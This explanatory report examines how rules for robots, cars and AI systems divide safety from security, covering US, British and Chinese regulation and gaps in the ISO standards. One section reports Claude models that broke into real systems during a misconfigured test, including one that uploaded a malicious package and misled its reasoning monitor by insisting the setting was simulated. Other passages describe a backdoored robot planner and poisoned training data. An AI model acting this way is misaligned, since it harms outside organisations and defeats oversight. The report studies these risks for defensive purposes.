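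| Sales of new connected cars with these systems by makers linked to China or Russia, even if they build the cars in the United States | Model year 2027 |
| Importing connectivity hardware from linked companies | Model year 2030, or 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year |

Manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control also cannot run commercial services with automated cars, according to Hogan Lovells' *US BIS final rule prohibits imports, sales of connected vehicles*. A Chinese-owned robotaxi company therefore cannot avoid the rule by buying American parts. Importers and manufacturers must declare each year that they comply.

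The department first considered six systems, including driver assistance and battery management. It reduced the six to two after receiving 57 submissions, which generally asked for a narrower rule and more time. Driver assistance can also steer and brake a car, so leaving it out leaves some of the danger unaddressed. The department reasoned that the communication links were among the main routes by which a foreign government could reach a car's data and controls. The Record's *US issues final rule barring Chinese, Russian connected car tech* adds that the rule applies only to passenger vehicles, because of supply-chain difficulties. A hijacked truck could do more damage than a hijacked car, so the rule's scope reflects what industry could manage as well as the danger.

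### The FCC's listing of foreign-made robots

On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio and telecommunications, added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security or people's safety. The FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) explains that the commission had to add them once a group of executive agencies had formally determined that they posed such a risk. The notice also lists foreign-made power inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid.

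Nearly every electronic device needs FCC authorisation before anyone can import, market or sell it in the United States, and equipment on the list cannot receive one. According to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), the listing covers a robot that:

- is mobile, for example because it can travel over the ground or avoid obstacles;
- operates at a distance from a person, using commands or sensor data;
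- weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), counting any docking station;
- has a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its navigation, perception, data collection or remote command.

The definition excludes cars, aircraft, medical devices and fixed industrial arms, so it is not based on how badly a machine could injure someone. For example, the arm in the welding cell could still come from abroad, but a new foreign robot vacuum could not.

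The listing also has less immediate effect than a full ban would. The FCC (2026) states that companies can keep importing and selling models it has already authorised, and that owners can keep using them. The listing does not affect sales to federal agencies, even of new models. Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) describes a proposal in a pending defence bill that would end some of these federal sales by stopping the military from buying humanoid robots from foreign adversaries.

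The determination's two reasons were that dependence on foreign robots could disrupt the economy and national security, and that attackers could use the robots' connections to spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots". K&L Gates reports that the determination cited real incidents: the access to thousands of home robots in early 2026, the Unitree flaws of September 2025, and an April 2025 report of a possible hidden access route in four-legged robots that gave remote control and a view through the camera. All three are good evidence of poor security in particular products, but weaker evidence about every robot made outside the United States.

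### What a ban by origin does not test

A robot is exempt from the listing if it is built in the United States and domestic parts make up at least 65% of the cost of its components. Demaitre (2026), in *MassRobotics shares member survey results around FCC restrictions*, reports that the threshold will rise to 75% in 2029. For any other robot, the maker needs a conditional approval from the Department of War, the current name of the Defense Department.

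Neither route necessarily involves checking whether the robot can hurt someone or whether a stranger can take it over. The content rule concerns only where the parts come from. An applicant for conditional approval must disclose its ownership, factories and suppliers, and give a dated plan for moving production to the United States, as Cleary Trade Watch explains. In ChinaTalk's *FCC's Adam Chan on the New Robot Rule* (2026), Chan, the FCC chairman's national security counsel, says the government does not want to grant broad exemptions for foreign production even to companies that pose no major security risk.

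The results can be odd, since a new German robot with excellent cybersecurity and a gentle arm would need an exemption, while an American robot with a factory-default password would not. The Unitree G1, a popular Chinese humanoid, remains on sale because the FCC authorised it earlier. The two American restrictions also treat ownership differently. The FCC's listing would not stop a Chinese company from selling robots it built in Ohio with mostly American parts, but the Commerce rule would stop it from selling connected cars built the same way.

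The listing would have blocked security fixes. Under rules in force since December 2025, makers of listed equipment cannot make minor changes, including software updates, to models that the FCC has already authorised. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) therefore suspended this effect on the day of the listing, until at least 1 January 2029. Without the waiver, a company could have kept selling a robot with a known weakness but would not have been allowed to fix it. Many robots will probably still be in use when the waiver ends, so the FCC should find a permanent solution.

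Changes to hardware still need separate permission, which matters if fixing a danger requires a new sensor or a stronger brake. Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) reports that the FCC granted the first such waiver for a robot in October. TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* identifies the recipient as Intel, which uses foreign-made robots in its factories.

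### Objections to the listing and its effects so far

Chan defends a blunt rule because a detailed one might take years to write, and companies named individually could sell through others. He also rejects the distinction between security and industrial policy, because a country that cannot make its own robots depends on those that can. He cites as precedent the Huawei and ZTE equipment that American telephone networks had to remove after coming to rely on it.

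The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots?* (2026) makes a similar case, arguing that storing a robot's data in the United States would not be enough because a foreign maker could still switch the robot off, withhold updates or direct it to attack someone. Acting before millions of such robots are in use is much cheaper than replacing them. The argument is persuasive for humanoids and other robots that can handle tools, but less so for a robot vacuum from an allied country.

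China's commerce ministry said the measure discriminates against Chinese companies while being presented as non-discriminatory. Chan replied that it names no country. It still affects China most, because China has roughly 85% of the world humanoid market, according to PBS's *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026).

American robot makers have a more practical objection. KrASIA's *US robot curbs lay bare industry's dependence on Chinese parts* cites an estimate that actuators, the motorised parts that move a humanoid's joints, account for 40% to 60% of its hardware cost. A maker that buys all its actuators abroad would therefore have at most 60% domestic content and fail the 65% test, even if every other part were American. It could still apply for conditional approval.

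Opinion in the industry is divided. Demaitre reports that MassRobotics, a Boston organisation that supports robotics firms, surveyed 14 companies about the ruling. Six called it beneficial and six detrimental, and companies that already manufactured in the United States tended to favour it. The sample is too small to represent the industry, but the pattern is what one would expect from a trade barrier.

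Researchers worried about losing access to cheap Chinese humanoids. For now, an organisation can import up to 4,000 units of a model for testing and development, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. The FCC has proposed cutting the limit to 40, which the foundation supports. Forty robots would be enough for most university laboratories but might be too few for a company that trains AI models on a large fleet.

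Few effects have been measured so far. Koetsier's *8 Experts Weigh In On The FCC Foreign Robot Ban* cites a model-based forecast by the market researcher IDC that the number of humanoids in the American market could be 41% lower by 2027 because of the listing. *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (Ma, 2026) reports that Unitree warned investors that it might be unable to sell future models in the United States. Unitree's third-quarter revenue rose by about 70% from a year earlier, to 665 million yuan, according to TechNode's *Unitree's first post-IPO report shows quarterly revenue growth of nearly 70%* (2026). This is weak evidence about the ban's effect, because the figure covers all countries and Unitree's existing models are still legal to sell.

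The FCC listed drones in December 2025, so the record for them is slightly longer. Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban* reports that Chinese exports of civilian drones to the United States fell by 60% to 70% from a year earlier after the listing of DJI, the largest maker. Chan credits the drone listing with more than $5 billion of investment. Neither figure measures whether attacks became rarer or people safer, and a reduction would be very hard to detect because there were no confirmed injuries from attacks on such robots beforehand.

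### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes one organisation responsible for how a self-driving car behaves. The government can authorise a car only if it can travel "safely and legally" without a person controlling or monitoring it. Ministers must set safety principles that aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised car needs an *authorised self-driving entity*, usually its manufacturer or software developer, which must ensure that the car continues to meet the test for authorisation. A person in the driving seat is generally not criminally responsible for how the car drives itself.

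The Act's test, like NIST's definition of "safe", describes a result, so the authorised entity has to deal with an intruder who can steer the car just as it would with low sun or a broken camera. Ministers can issue compliance notices and fines, and can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The entity also commits an offence if it withholds safety information from the authorities, the kind of conduct that led to Cruise's fine in the United States.

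The detailed engineering of cybersecurity is handled mainly in vehicle approval, a separate process where UN Regulation 155 applies. This division is sensible as long as information moves between the two. A car may become vulnerable three years after its approval, and the duty to keep it safe would then matter more than the original certificate. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame, which should make it easier to find out whether a fault or an intruder caused a crash.

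Much of this depends on further rules. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small commercial pilots without a safety driver from spring 2026 and put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

Owners also have some responsibility. Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer normally pays first when an automated car causes an accident while driving itself. But it can limit what it pays an owner who failed to install an update they knew, or should have known, was critical for safety. An owner who ignores a fix for a remote-control flaw may therefore bear part of the loss.

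For other machines, British regulators have broader powers than OSHA. The Health and Safety Executive, the workplace regulator, can order an employer to stop using a dangerous robot at once, without going to court first. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 also places duties on those who design, make, import or supply equipment for work. For connected products in the home, rules in force since April 2024 ban universal default passwords and require makers to say how long they will provide security updates. These rules apply even if a hijacked product could not injure anyone.

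### China's separate vehicle standards

China has separate mandatory standards for a car's cybersecurity and its driving functions, but the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is responsible for both. The cybersecurity standard, GB 44495-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since 1 January 2026. Like UN Regulation 155, it requires the maker to have a system for managing cyber risks, and adds technical requirements and test methods for the car itself. A companion standard covers software updates.

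In September 2025 the ministry published a draft mandatory standard for driver-assistance systems that control both steering and speed, planned to take effect in 2027. It covers how well the system handles traffic and whether the driver is paying attention. The titles of both standards contain the ambiguous word *anquan*, but the cybersecurity standard's title makes the meaning clear with the compound *xinxi anquan*, "information security".

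China's State Administration for Market Regulation handles recalls and can order them. It uses this power for design limits as well as broken parts. In September 2025 Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7 cars because their motorway driver assistance might not recognise or respond properly to some unusual situations. The remedy was a software update. Earlier that year the two authorities had told carmakers not to use remote updates to conceal defects.

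China also has an unusually strict reporting rule. Since September 2021, makers of network products have had to report a vulnerability to the ministry within two days of learning of it, even if nobody has exploited it. The European Union's new reporting duty covers only vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. Early reports help an authority warn users, but they also create a list of unfixed vulnerabilities. In 2023 researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned that China's intelligence service can obtain these reports. The rule could therefore weaken other countries' national security while improving cybersecurity in China.

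The ministry has set up a standards committee for humanoid robots, and the committee published a framework in early 2026. One of the framework's six parts covers safety and ethics, and the others include components, computing, complete machines and their uses. The Chinese title of the safety part uses only *anquan*, which can mean safety or security, so it is unclear from the title whether that part covers cybersecurity. The framework is mainly a plan for later standards, and buyers cannot yet test a robot against it.

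China has also restricted machines on national security grounds. From 2021, some military and government sites barred Tesla cars because of their cameras. In 2024 a Chinese industry association announced that Tesla's Shanghai-built models had met data security requirements, and Tesla said that local authorities had begun to lift the restrictions. The test covered data security and would not have ruled out a harmful update later, but it gave a foreign maker a technical standard to meet.

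### Who must act on a dangerous flaw

The table applies the three systems to a flaw that lets a stranger move a machine dangerously but has not yet injured anyone.

| Machine | Who must act | What an authority can do |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot, United States | Employer | OSHA can fine the employer, and can ask a court to stop the work |
| Car, United States | Manufacturer | NHTSA can order a recall |
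| Home robot, United States | Maker, importer or seller | CPSC can order a repair, replacement or refund |
| Surgical robot, United States | Manufacturer | FDA can refuse it before sale or order a recall |
| Self-driving car, Britain | Authorised self-driving entity | Ministers can suspend or withdraw its authorisation |
| Warehouse robot, Britain | Employer, with duties on makers and suppliers | Health and Safety Executive can prohibit its use |
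| Car, China | Manufacturer | Ministry can refuse approval of a new type; market regulator can order a recall |

The manufacturer is usually the right party to hold responsible, because it can correct every copy of the software at once. The arrangement for American warehouse robots is the weakest. If the manufacturer declines to fix a flaw, each employer has to discover it and protect its own workers, and no federal safety agency has clear power to make the manufacturer help. Employers can reduce the risk by requiring security updates in the purchase contract.

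The FCC's listing does not fill this gap. It can keep a new foreign model out of the warehouse, but it does not require anyone to repair the robots already there, and it does not apply to a robot that meets the American content rule.

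## Which dangers fit neither safety nor security rules?

Five kinds of danger have no clear place in the engineering standards, which mostly divide dangers by cause. In some, a person causes harm without breaking into a computer. In others, an AI system causes harm even though nobody attacked it and no part failed. Separately, ISO has not finished the standards meant for humanoid and legged robots.

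Laws that require a safe result, such as Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, cover most of these dangers anyway. But engineers use standards to decide what to test, so a danger that no standard clearly covers may go untested.

| Danger | Document with the best claim | What may exclude it | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered road sign | ISO 21448, as part of the car's surroundings | ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats; ISO/SAE 21434 excludes systems outside the car | Car maker and road authority |
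| Driver who deliberately defeats a safety check | ISO/SAE 21434, if the trick exploits a vulnerability | ISO 21448 excludes feature abuse | Driver, and the car maker once the trick is known |
| Corrupted training data | ISO/PAS 8800 for the data; ISO/SAE 21434 for the attack | ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats | Developer who chose the data |
| Harmful instruction from an authorised user | None clearly | ISO 21448 does not count use intended to cause harm as misuse | User, and the manufacturer for the most dangerous actions |
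| AI that causes harm with no attacker or broken part | ISO 21448, for cars only | ISO 26262 covers faults; ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks | Developer of the AI system |

### Tape on a speed limit sign

In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee stuck a short strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign to lengthen the middle bar of the 3. The camera systems of two 2016 Teslas read the sign as 85, and one car began to speed up under cruise control. Mobileye, which made the camera system, said that a person could misread the sign too, and did not consider fooling the camera an attack.

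The tape lengthened a bar on the sign without anyone breaking into a computer, and a splash of mud could do the same. ISO places hazards from "passive infrastructure", which would include road signs, under ISO 21448. One of its examples of a functional insufficiency is a system that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification left it out. The muddy sign therefore belongs there, but the taped sign may not, because the standard excludes cybersecurity threats and its definitions do not settle whether tampering with something outside the car is one.

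The security standard is also unclear about the taped sign. According to Cybellum's *ISO SAE 21434 FAQ*, a guide from a company that sells security software, ISO/SAE 21434 is limited to items inside the vehicle or on its perimeter. Engineers may consider outside systems, but they are not in scope. Because the sign is outside the vehicle and the camera that reads it is inside, a security team could reasonably include or exclude the tape. If it excludes the tape and the safety team assumes that deliberate tampering belongs to security, neither team tests the taped sign.

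ISO 34502, a framework for evaluating automated driving on motorways, excludes misuse, the design of controls and displays, and cybersecurity (ISO, 2022). A manufacturer that relies on it needs other tests for all three.

A car can guard against both mud and tape by comparing the camera's reading with the speed limit stored in its map and rejecting a sudden jump from 35 to 85. The two causes differ more in how often they lead to errors. Mud lands on signs at random, while someone with tape can choose a sign just before a sharp bend. If 10,000 cars pass that sign each day and 2% of them are a model that misreads it, the tape causes 200 errors a day in one dangerous place. A failure rate based on ordinary dirty signs would greatly underestimate this risk.

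The car maker's safety team is the best group to handle altered road signs because it already tests unusual signs. The security team can supply the worst alterations researchers have found for those tests. The road authority is responsible for replacing altered signs, and cars could report signs that don't match the map.

### A driver who fools the hands-on check

Many driver-assistance systems check that the driver's hands are on the steering wheel. Some drivers have defeated the check by attaching a weight that imitates the pull of a hand. In 2018 NHTSA told the company selling one such weight, the Autopilot Buddy, to stop.

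Whether ISO 21448 covers the weight depends on whether its use counts as misuse or *feature abuse*. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2019), the forerunner of the current standard, defined feature abuse as intentional alteration of the system's operation. The 2022 edition defines it as deliberate actions that "clearly violate the system's intended use". Both editions include reasonably foreseeable misuse and exclude feature abuse, but the new wording may change how some cases are classified.

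| Driver's action | 2019 forerunner | 2022 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Falls asleep while supervising the car | Misuse | Misuse |
| Switches on a motorway system in a town | Misuse | Misuse |
| Hangs a weight on the steering wheel | Unclear, since the system itself is unchanged | Probably feature abuse |
| Alters the software to remove the check | Feature abuse | Feature abuse |

The driver in the town is the hardest case to reconcile with the new definition. ISO counts switching on an automated system outside the conditions in the user manual as misuse, even though the driver may have deliberately ignored those instructions. Engineers therefore have to rely on the word "clearly" to distinguish this driver from the one with the weight, and two engineers could disagree about where to draw the line.

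There is a good argument for excluding abuse, because a maker cannot design against every determined owner, and a driver who defeats a safety check should answer for it under traffic law. But the pedestrian in front of the car had no say, and a maker can easily foresee a trick that other companies sell online. The maker should treat a trick that common as foreseeable misuse, whatever the definition says. It could, for example, use a camera that watches the driver's eyes, which is much harder to fool with a weight.

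The security standard, ISO/SAE 21434, is a poor substitute here. The steering wheel sensor cannot distinguish a hand from a weight. An engineer could call that a vulnerability, but stronger passwords or encryption would not help. The standard is better suited to the driver who alters the software, because access controls can prevent the alteration.

### Corrupted training data

Suppose an attacker plants misleading pictures in the training data for the welding cell's vision model, so that the model fails to detect anyone wearing a certain badge. NIST's framework, the AI Act and ISO/PAS 8800 each cover part of this attack. The threat assessment under ISO 10218 could easily miss it, because it may have happened months earlier at the model's supplier, where the integrator couldn't see it. Section 1.1.9 of the Machinery Regulation may not help either, since the training pictures may never be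 in the machine.

The bigger difficulty is noticing the attack. Suppose the supplier tests the model on 100,000 pictures and it finds the person in 99.8% of them, which leaves 200 misses. If the badge appears in one picture in a million, the test set has only about a 10% chance of containing one. If it does, that picture is just one more miss among 200, and nobody has a reason to examine it.

*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) showed on a physical robot in a laboratory that a task planner with corrupted training could behave normally until a trigger word made it act harmfully.

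After an accident, the diagnosis determines whether the repair works. A developer who mistakes the weakness caused by the planted pictures for an ordinary performance limit will probably collect more pictures of workers, add them to the old set and retrain. The planted pictures then stay in the data, and the new model may have the same weakness.

The developer that chose the data should therefore be responsible for both explanations. It can record where each group of pictures came from and keep a digital fingerprint of the approved set, which would reveal later changes. If an accident looks suspicious, it can train a second model without the doubtful source and compare the two. An integrator cannot do any of this alone, but it can require the records in the purchase contract. The record of sources matters more than the fingerprint, which does not help if the pictures were already bad when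 the developer approved them.

### Harmful instructions from an authorised user

Robots that take spoken or written instructions create another gap. If the owner of a home robot tells it to push someone down the stairs, access controls do not stop the order because the owner has access. The software is unaltered and the robot works as designed. ISO's definition of misuse for cars excludes use "with the intention to cause harm", and the same definition applied to robots would exclude this order.

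Criminal law already covers an owner who tells a robot to hurt someone. Unlike a hammer, a robot can carry out the instruction while its owner is miles away, and a system that understands language can recognise at least some harmful requests. These differences weaken the argument that robot makers should be treated like toolmakers, who have never had to prevent customers from attacking people with hammers.

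The owner may also cause harm by accident, for example by asking a robot to clean a bathroom with both bleach and an acidic descaler, which together give off chlorine gas. A manufacturer should handle this foreseeable mistake in the ordinary safety assessment.

Researchers usually treat the deliberate version as an attack. Li and colleagues list it among the dangers to a robot's planning as a *jailbreak*, in which someone words a request to get around the model's safety limits. Under that definition, a robot whose maker set no limits cannot be jailbroken, even though it is more dangerous than one with limits.

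Refusing every suspicious instruction would be impractical. Suppose 10,000 home robots each receive 100 instructions a day, and one of those million instructions is meant to hurt someone. A filter that catches 99% of harmful instructions and wrongly refuses 1% of harmless ones would refuse about 10,000 harmless instructions a day to stop one attack. People would soon look for a way to switch the filter off. The manufacturer would do better to reserve refusals for a short list of severe actions and limit the robot's speed and force in every case, which also protects people when the filter fails.

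### Harm with no attacker and no broken part

The closest well-documented case involved software rather than robots. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests in which the model was instructed to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access.

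In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target.

No outsider had tampered with the models. Anthropic found that they had recklessly kept pursuing the task when this could cause harm, and had interpreted evidence in biased ways that justified continuing. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it was not. When researchers replayed parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, it still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no attempt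 by the models to hide what they had done.

This case is only partly an example of harm without a fault. Someone had misconfigured the test, the models had instructions to attack something, and they ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its released products. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. The open connection explains how the models reached real systems, but not why Mythos 5 continued despite the evidence.

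The two ways of separating safety from security classify these incidents differently. The incidents were a safety problem if the distinction depends on intent, because nobody acted with malice. If it depends on the direction of harm, they were a security problem for the organisations whose systems the models entered, and a safety problem for Anthropic, whose product harmed its surroundings. The organisations needed the same defences as against a human intruder, but only Anthropic could correct the models.

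ISO 21448 could cover comparable behaviour in a car, because ISO lists unexpected behaviour of a decision-making algorithm among the causes of hazards. ISO 10218 has no equivalent clause for robots. The Machinery Regulation's limits on self-evolving systems come closer to covering such behaviour, but they may not apply to a model that stays fixed after training.

One of Anthropic's monitoring systems read its models' written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. Anthropic found that this system would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. Robot developers also train and test in simulators, so a robot's planning model could conceivably mistake a real environment for a simulation while people are nearby. The device that stops the robot should therefore rely on its own sensors and ignore the planning model's explanation.

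The other finding was that Anthropic's checks before release had not warned of behaviour this severe, partly because the company had never set a cybersecurity exercise that both had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real. It has since added one. In a recreation of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. A similar test for a delivery robot would close every permitted route and check whether the robot stops or pushes through a barrier, which tests of brake reliability don't measure.

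### Humanoid and legged robots

Humanoids are still rare. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, announced that companies sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids in 2025, out of almost 250,000 professional service robots (LiveNews.co.nz, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, 2026). The federation lists safety standards among the obstacles to wider use.

ISO 10218 leaves out homes, public places and moving platforms, but other documents cover some of these:

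| Document | Robots it covers | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482, 2014 edition | Personal care robots | In use |
| ISO 13482, second edition | Service robots in personal and commercial settings | Final draft awaiting approval |
| ISO 25785-1 | Legged and other self-balancing robots in workplaces closed to the public | Committee draft |
| ISO 25874 | Industrial and service robots that ISO 10218 and ISO 13482 do not cover | Working draft |

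A safety standard therefore does exist for robots in the home. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* describes the new edition of ISO 13482 as covering physical contact between people and robots and adding information on functional safety. ISO registered the final draft for approval in July 2025 but had not published it by September 2026, when Le Fil Robotique reported on its status. An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), contained no requirements for service robots that travel in road traffic or carry people.

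Legged robots need their own standard mainly because cutting the power, which usually makes a fixed arm safe, can make a two-legged robot fall over. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, the draft of ISO 25785-1, defines the robots it covers as those that need active control to stay balanced.

If a humanoid robot 1.7 metres tall and weighing 70 kg tips over like a rigid pole, it releases about 580 joules, and its head hits the ground at about 7 metres per second. That is more than five times the energy of the earlier example of a powerful industrial arm, a 100 kg mass moving at 1.5 metres per second. A real robot's knees would probably buckle and soften the fall, but the robot could still badly injure a child beside it.

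The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. This could exclude some current humanoids, which often need a human to operate them remotely, according to the International Federation of Robotics. The draft would still cover a humanoid that walks by itself and gets remote help only with its hands, but not one that a person steers all the time, even though a fall would be equally dangerous.

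Le Fil Robotique points out that the same humanoid can come under different standards on a production line and in a service job. In a supermarket, a robot that carries boxes from the storeroom to the shelves could pass from the scope of ISO 25785-1 to that of ISO 13482 on the way. The manufacturer would have to satisfy both standards or limit the robot to one of the two areas.

### National guidelines

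South Korea plans to deploy robots before it can fully check their safety. *휴머노이드 가이드라인 마련 착수…내년 시범보급 등 확산 대응* (김, 2026) reports that the government intends to buy and distribute about 1,700 robots in 2027 and about 5,000 in total by 2030. Officials only began drafting humanoid safety guidelines in October 2026, and a planned certification centre is due to open in 2030. The guidelines must cover falls, dropped objects and AI misjudgements as well as weight and walking speed. Existing workplace rules call for fences around industrial robots, but fencing in a humanoid would defeat its purpose of walking among people.

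China is further ahead on published standards. 北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), an interview with one of the drafters, describes the country's first six national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027. They include a recommended maximum speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, about half a normal strolling speed. At that speed, the 70 kg humanoid has about 9 joules of kinetic energy, so the limit helps with bumps but does little about the 580 joules of a fall.

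Most of the figures in the interview concern performance. For example, a humanoid must update its information about its own posture at least 200 times a second and succeed in at least 90% of attempts to grasp a rigid object with one arm. Both are sensible minimums for a working machine, and the first also helps it keep its balance. But a robot could meet the grasping requirement and still fail with one object in ten, which is too often if the object is a pan of hot oil. According to 김, Chinese companies and research institutes are also developing safety standards for industry, homes and public services.

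*Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (Jin, 2026) reports on a new international standard that tests how well walking robots handle stairs, slopes and obstacles. A robot that climbs stairs well is less likely to fall on someone, but a good score would not prove that it is safe in other respects. For example, the test would not show whether a stranger could take control of it.

### Extending the old standards or creating new categories

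Supporters of extending existing standards can point out that the law already covers humanoid robots. The law firm SKW Schwarz explains that the EU generally classifies them as machinery, so they need a conformity assessment and CE marking before sale. The basic method of listing hazards and reducing them applies to legged robots as well as robot arms. According to 김, ISO is extending its existing robot standards by expanding what they require engineers to assess.

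Le Fil Robotique reports that Peggy Johnson, who runs the humanoid robot maker Agility Robotics, has also called for voluntary standards that build on work at the standards bodies ISO, NIST and ASTM. Agility would benefit from avoiding stricter rules, but the argument still has merit, because new categories create new boundaries that engineers can also disagree about. A separate standard for "harmful instructions", for instance, would need a rule for an owner who did not know that two cleaning products were dangerous together.

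The argument for new categories is that sorting dangers by cause fails when nobody knows the cause. Li and colleagues propose sorting them by the part of the system where they begin: perception, cognition, planning, action and interaction, and *agentic systems* with memory and tools. A misread sign then belongs to perception whether someone put tape on it or mud covered it, and a team can start work before anyone has established intent. The scheme also follows errors from one part to the next, as when a misread sign leads to a dangerous route. But Li and colleagues built it mainly around attacks. Of the 13 types of threat in their summary, only cascading failure clearly needs no attacker, so worn sensors and dirty lenses would have to be added.

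In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety and paid less attention to cybersecurity and standards. A committee writing new categories now would therefore have limited evidence for some of them.

Extending existing standards is the better choice for altered signs, corrupted data and legged robots. Most of the necessary tests already exist, and the main task is to assign responsibility for each danger. ISO could settle the case of the taped sign by adding one sentence to the planned revision of ISO 21448. Harmful instructions and reckless behaviour by an AI system need new kinds of tests, because a failure rate does not show what a robot will do when it cannot finish its task safely. ISO could add these tests to existing standards rather than create a new family of documents.

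Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, reported in October that humanoids could be working without fences within 18 months, by about April 2028, but the Korean industry does not expect a dedicated international standard before about 2029. *Machines mobiles autonomes* (2026), from INRS, the French institute for occupational safety, already warns that companies are selling autonomous mobile machines as compliant although the technology is not fully mature. An employer who wants a humanoid before a standard exists should ask the manufacturer what happens if the robot loses power beside a person, and ask to see the test.

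## What happens when a safety measure and a security measure conflict?

Engineers can resolve many conflicts between safety and security by applying the two measures to different people, places or messages. For example, a door can open freely from the inside and stay locked from the outside. Where no such design exists, the standards mostly put people's safety first, but each company still has to work out how to apply that rule to its own machine.

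### An emergency stop that anyone can press

The welding cell has an emergency stop button beside the hand-over area. Anyone who sees the arm heading for a colleague must be able to press it at once, including a visitor with no account on the system. A security engineer normally wants the controller to check who sent a command and whether that person has permission, because otherwise an intruder could halt production at will.

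The integrator can satisfy both by keeping the button off the network and wiring it directly to the circuit that cuts power to the motors, so it needs no login. Someone would have to be in the factory to misuse it, and they could stop only one cell. A stop command sent over the network could reach every cell in the building, so it should require authentication. Restarting the arm should also require permission, because the person who restarts it must first check that nobody is inside the cell.

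Login lockouts cause a similar problem. Many systems block an account after several wrong passwords, so an attacker could enter wrong passwords to lock out the chlorine pump's operator during an overdose. MITRE's *Account Use Policies* (2019), part of a catalogue of defences for industrial systems, advises considering how lockouts relate to equipment that may affect safety. Rockwell Automation's *Security Requirements for IEC 62443-4-2*, guidance from a maker of industrial controllers, calls for preventing the lockout of essential users, who need continuous physical access to the devices. The water utility could apply lockouts only to remote accounts and let a panel inside the control room always accept a command to lower the dose, relying on the room's lock instead of a password.

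### How far the arm moves during a message check

Some stop signals have to travel as messages, for example from a radio pendant that a worker carries around the cell. The controller must check each message to reject forgeries, and this takes time. In the earlier calculation, the arm moved at 1.5 metres per second and the person at 1.6, so each extra second of delay adds 3.1 metres to the separation distance. The delays below are assumptions, because actual delays depend on the equipment.

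| Check on the message | Added delay | Extra movement of the arm | Separation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 s | 0 | 2.45 m |
| Controller verifies a code in the message | 0.02 s | 3 cm | 2.51 m |
| Separate server verifies the code | 0.2 s | 30 cm | 3.07 m |
| Worker types a password | 5 s | 7.5 m | 17.95 m |

An automatic check in the controller requires about 6 centimetres of extra floor space, which most factories can spare, but a password would make the cell unusable.

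The integrator has to plan for the longest delay, not the average. A check that usually takes 0.02 seconds might take ten times as long when someone floods the network with traffic. One solution is to authenticate permission to move instead of the command to stop. The pendant sends a coded "keep going" message every 0.02 seconds, and the arm stops if 0.06 seconds pass without a valid one. An intruder cannot forge the permission without the secret key, and the stop no longer depends on any message getting through. The wait adds up to 19 centimetres to the separation distance. But anyone who jams the radio can stop the arm. A forced stop is usually tolerable for a welding robot, but it could be dangerous for a vehicle.

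The *Rail Code of Practice for Security-Informed Safety*, from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), says that a security mechanism of this kind is arguably part of the safety system if the safety system depends on what the mechanism guarantees. The pendant's check clearly meets that condition, so the integrator should include it in the reliability calculation and the timing tests.

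The OPC Foundation, which publishes communication standards for industrial equipment, limits its specification for safety messages to functional safety. The specification calls for a separate threat analysis of the finished application. Its compliance tests do not cover security, so a buyer cannot take a passed test as evidence that the messages resist forgery.

### A door that loses power

NPSA gives the example of an access system that stays locked when it fails. Such a system is *fail-secure*, because an attacker cannot get in, but it is not *fail-safe*, because staff cannot escape a fire.

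Suppose a warehouse keeps its mobile robots in a fenced area with electrically locked doors. If the doors unlock when the power fails, a thief can get in by cutting the power. Unlocking could also endanger workers, because the robots run on batteries and may still be moving when someone walks in. If the doors stay locked, a technician inside could be trapped with a burning battery.

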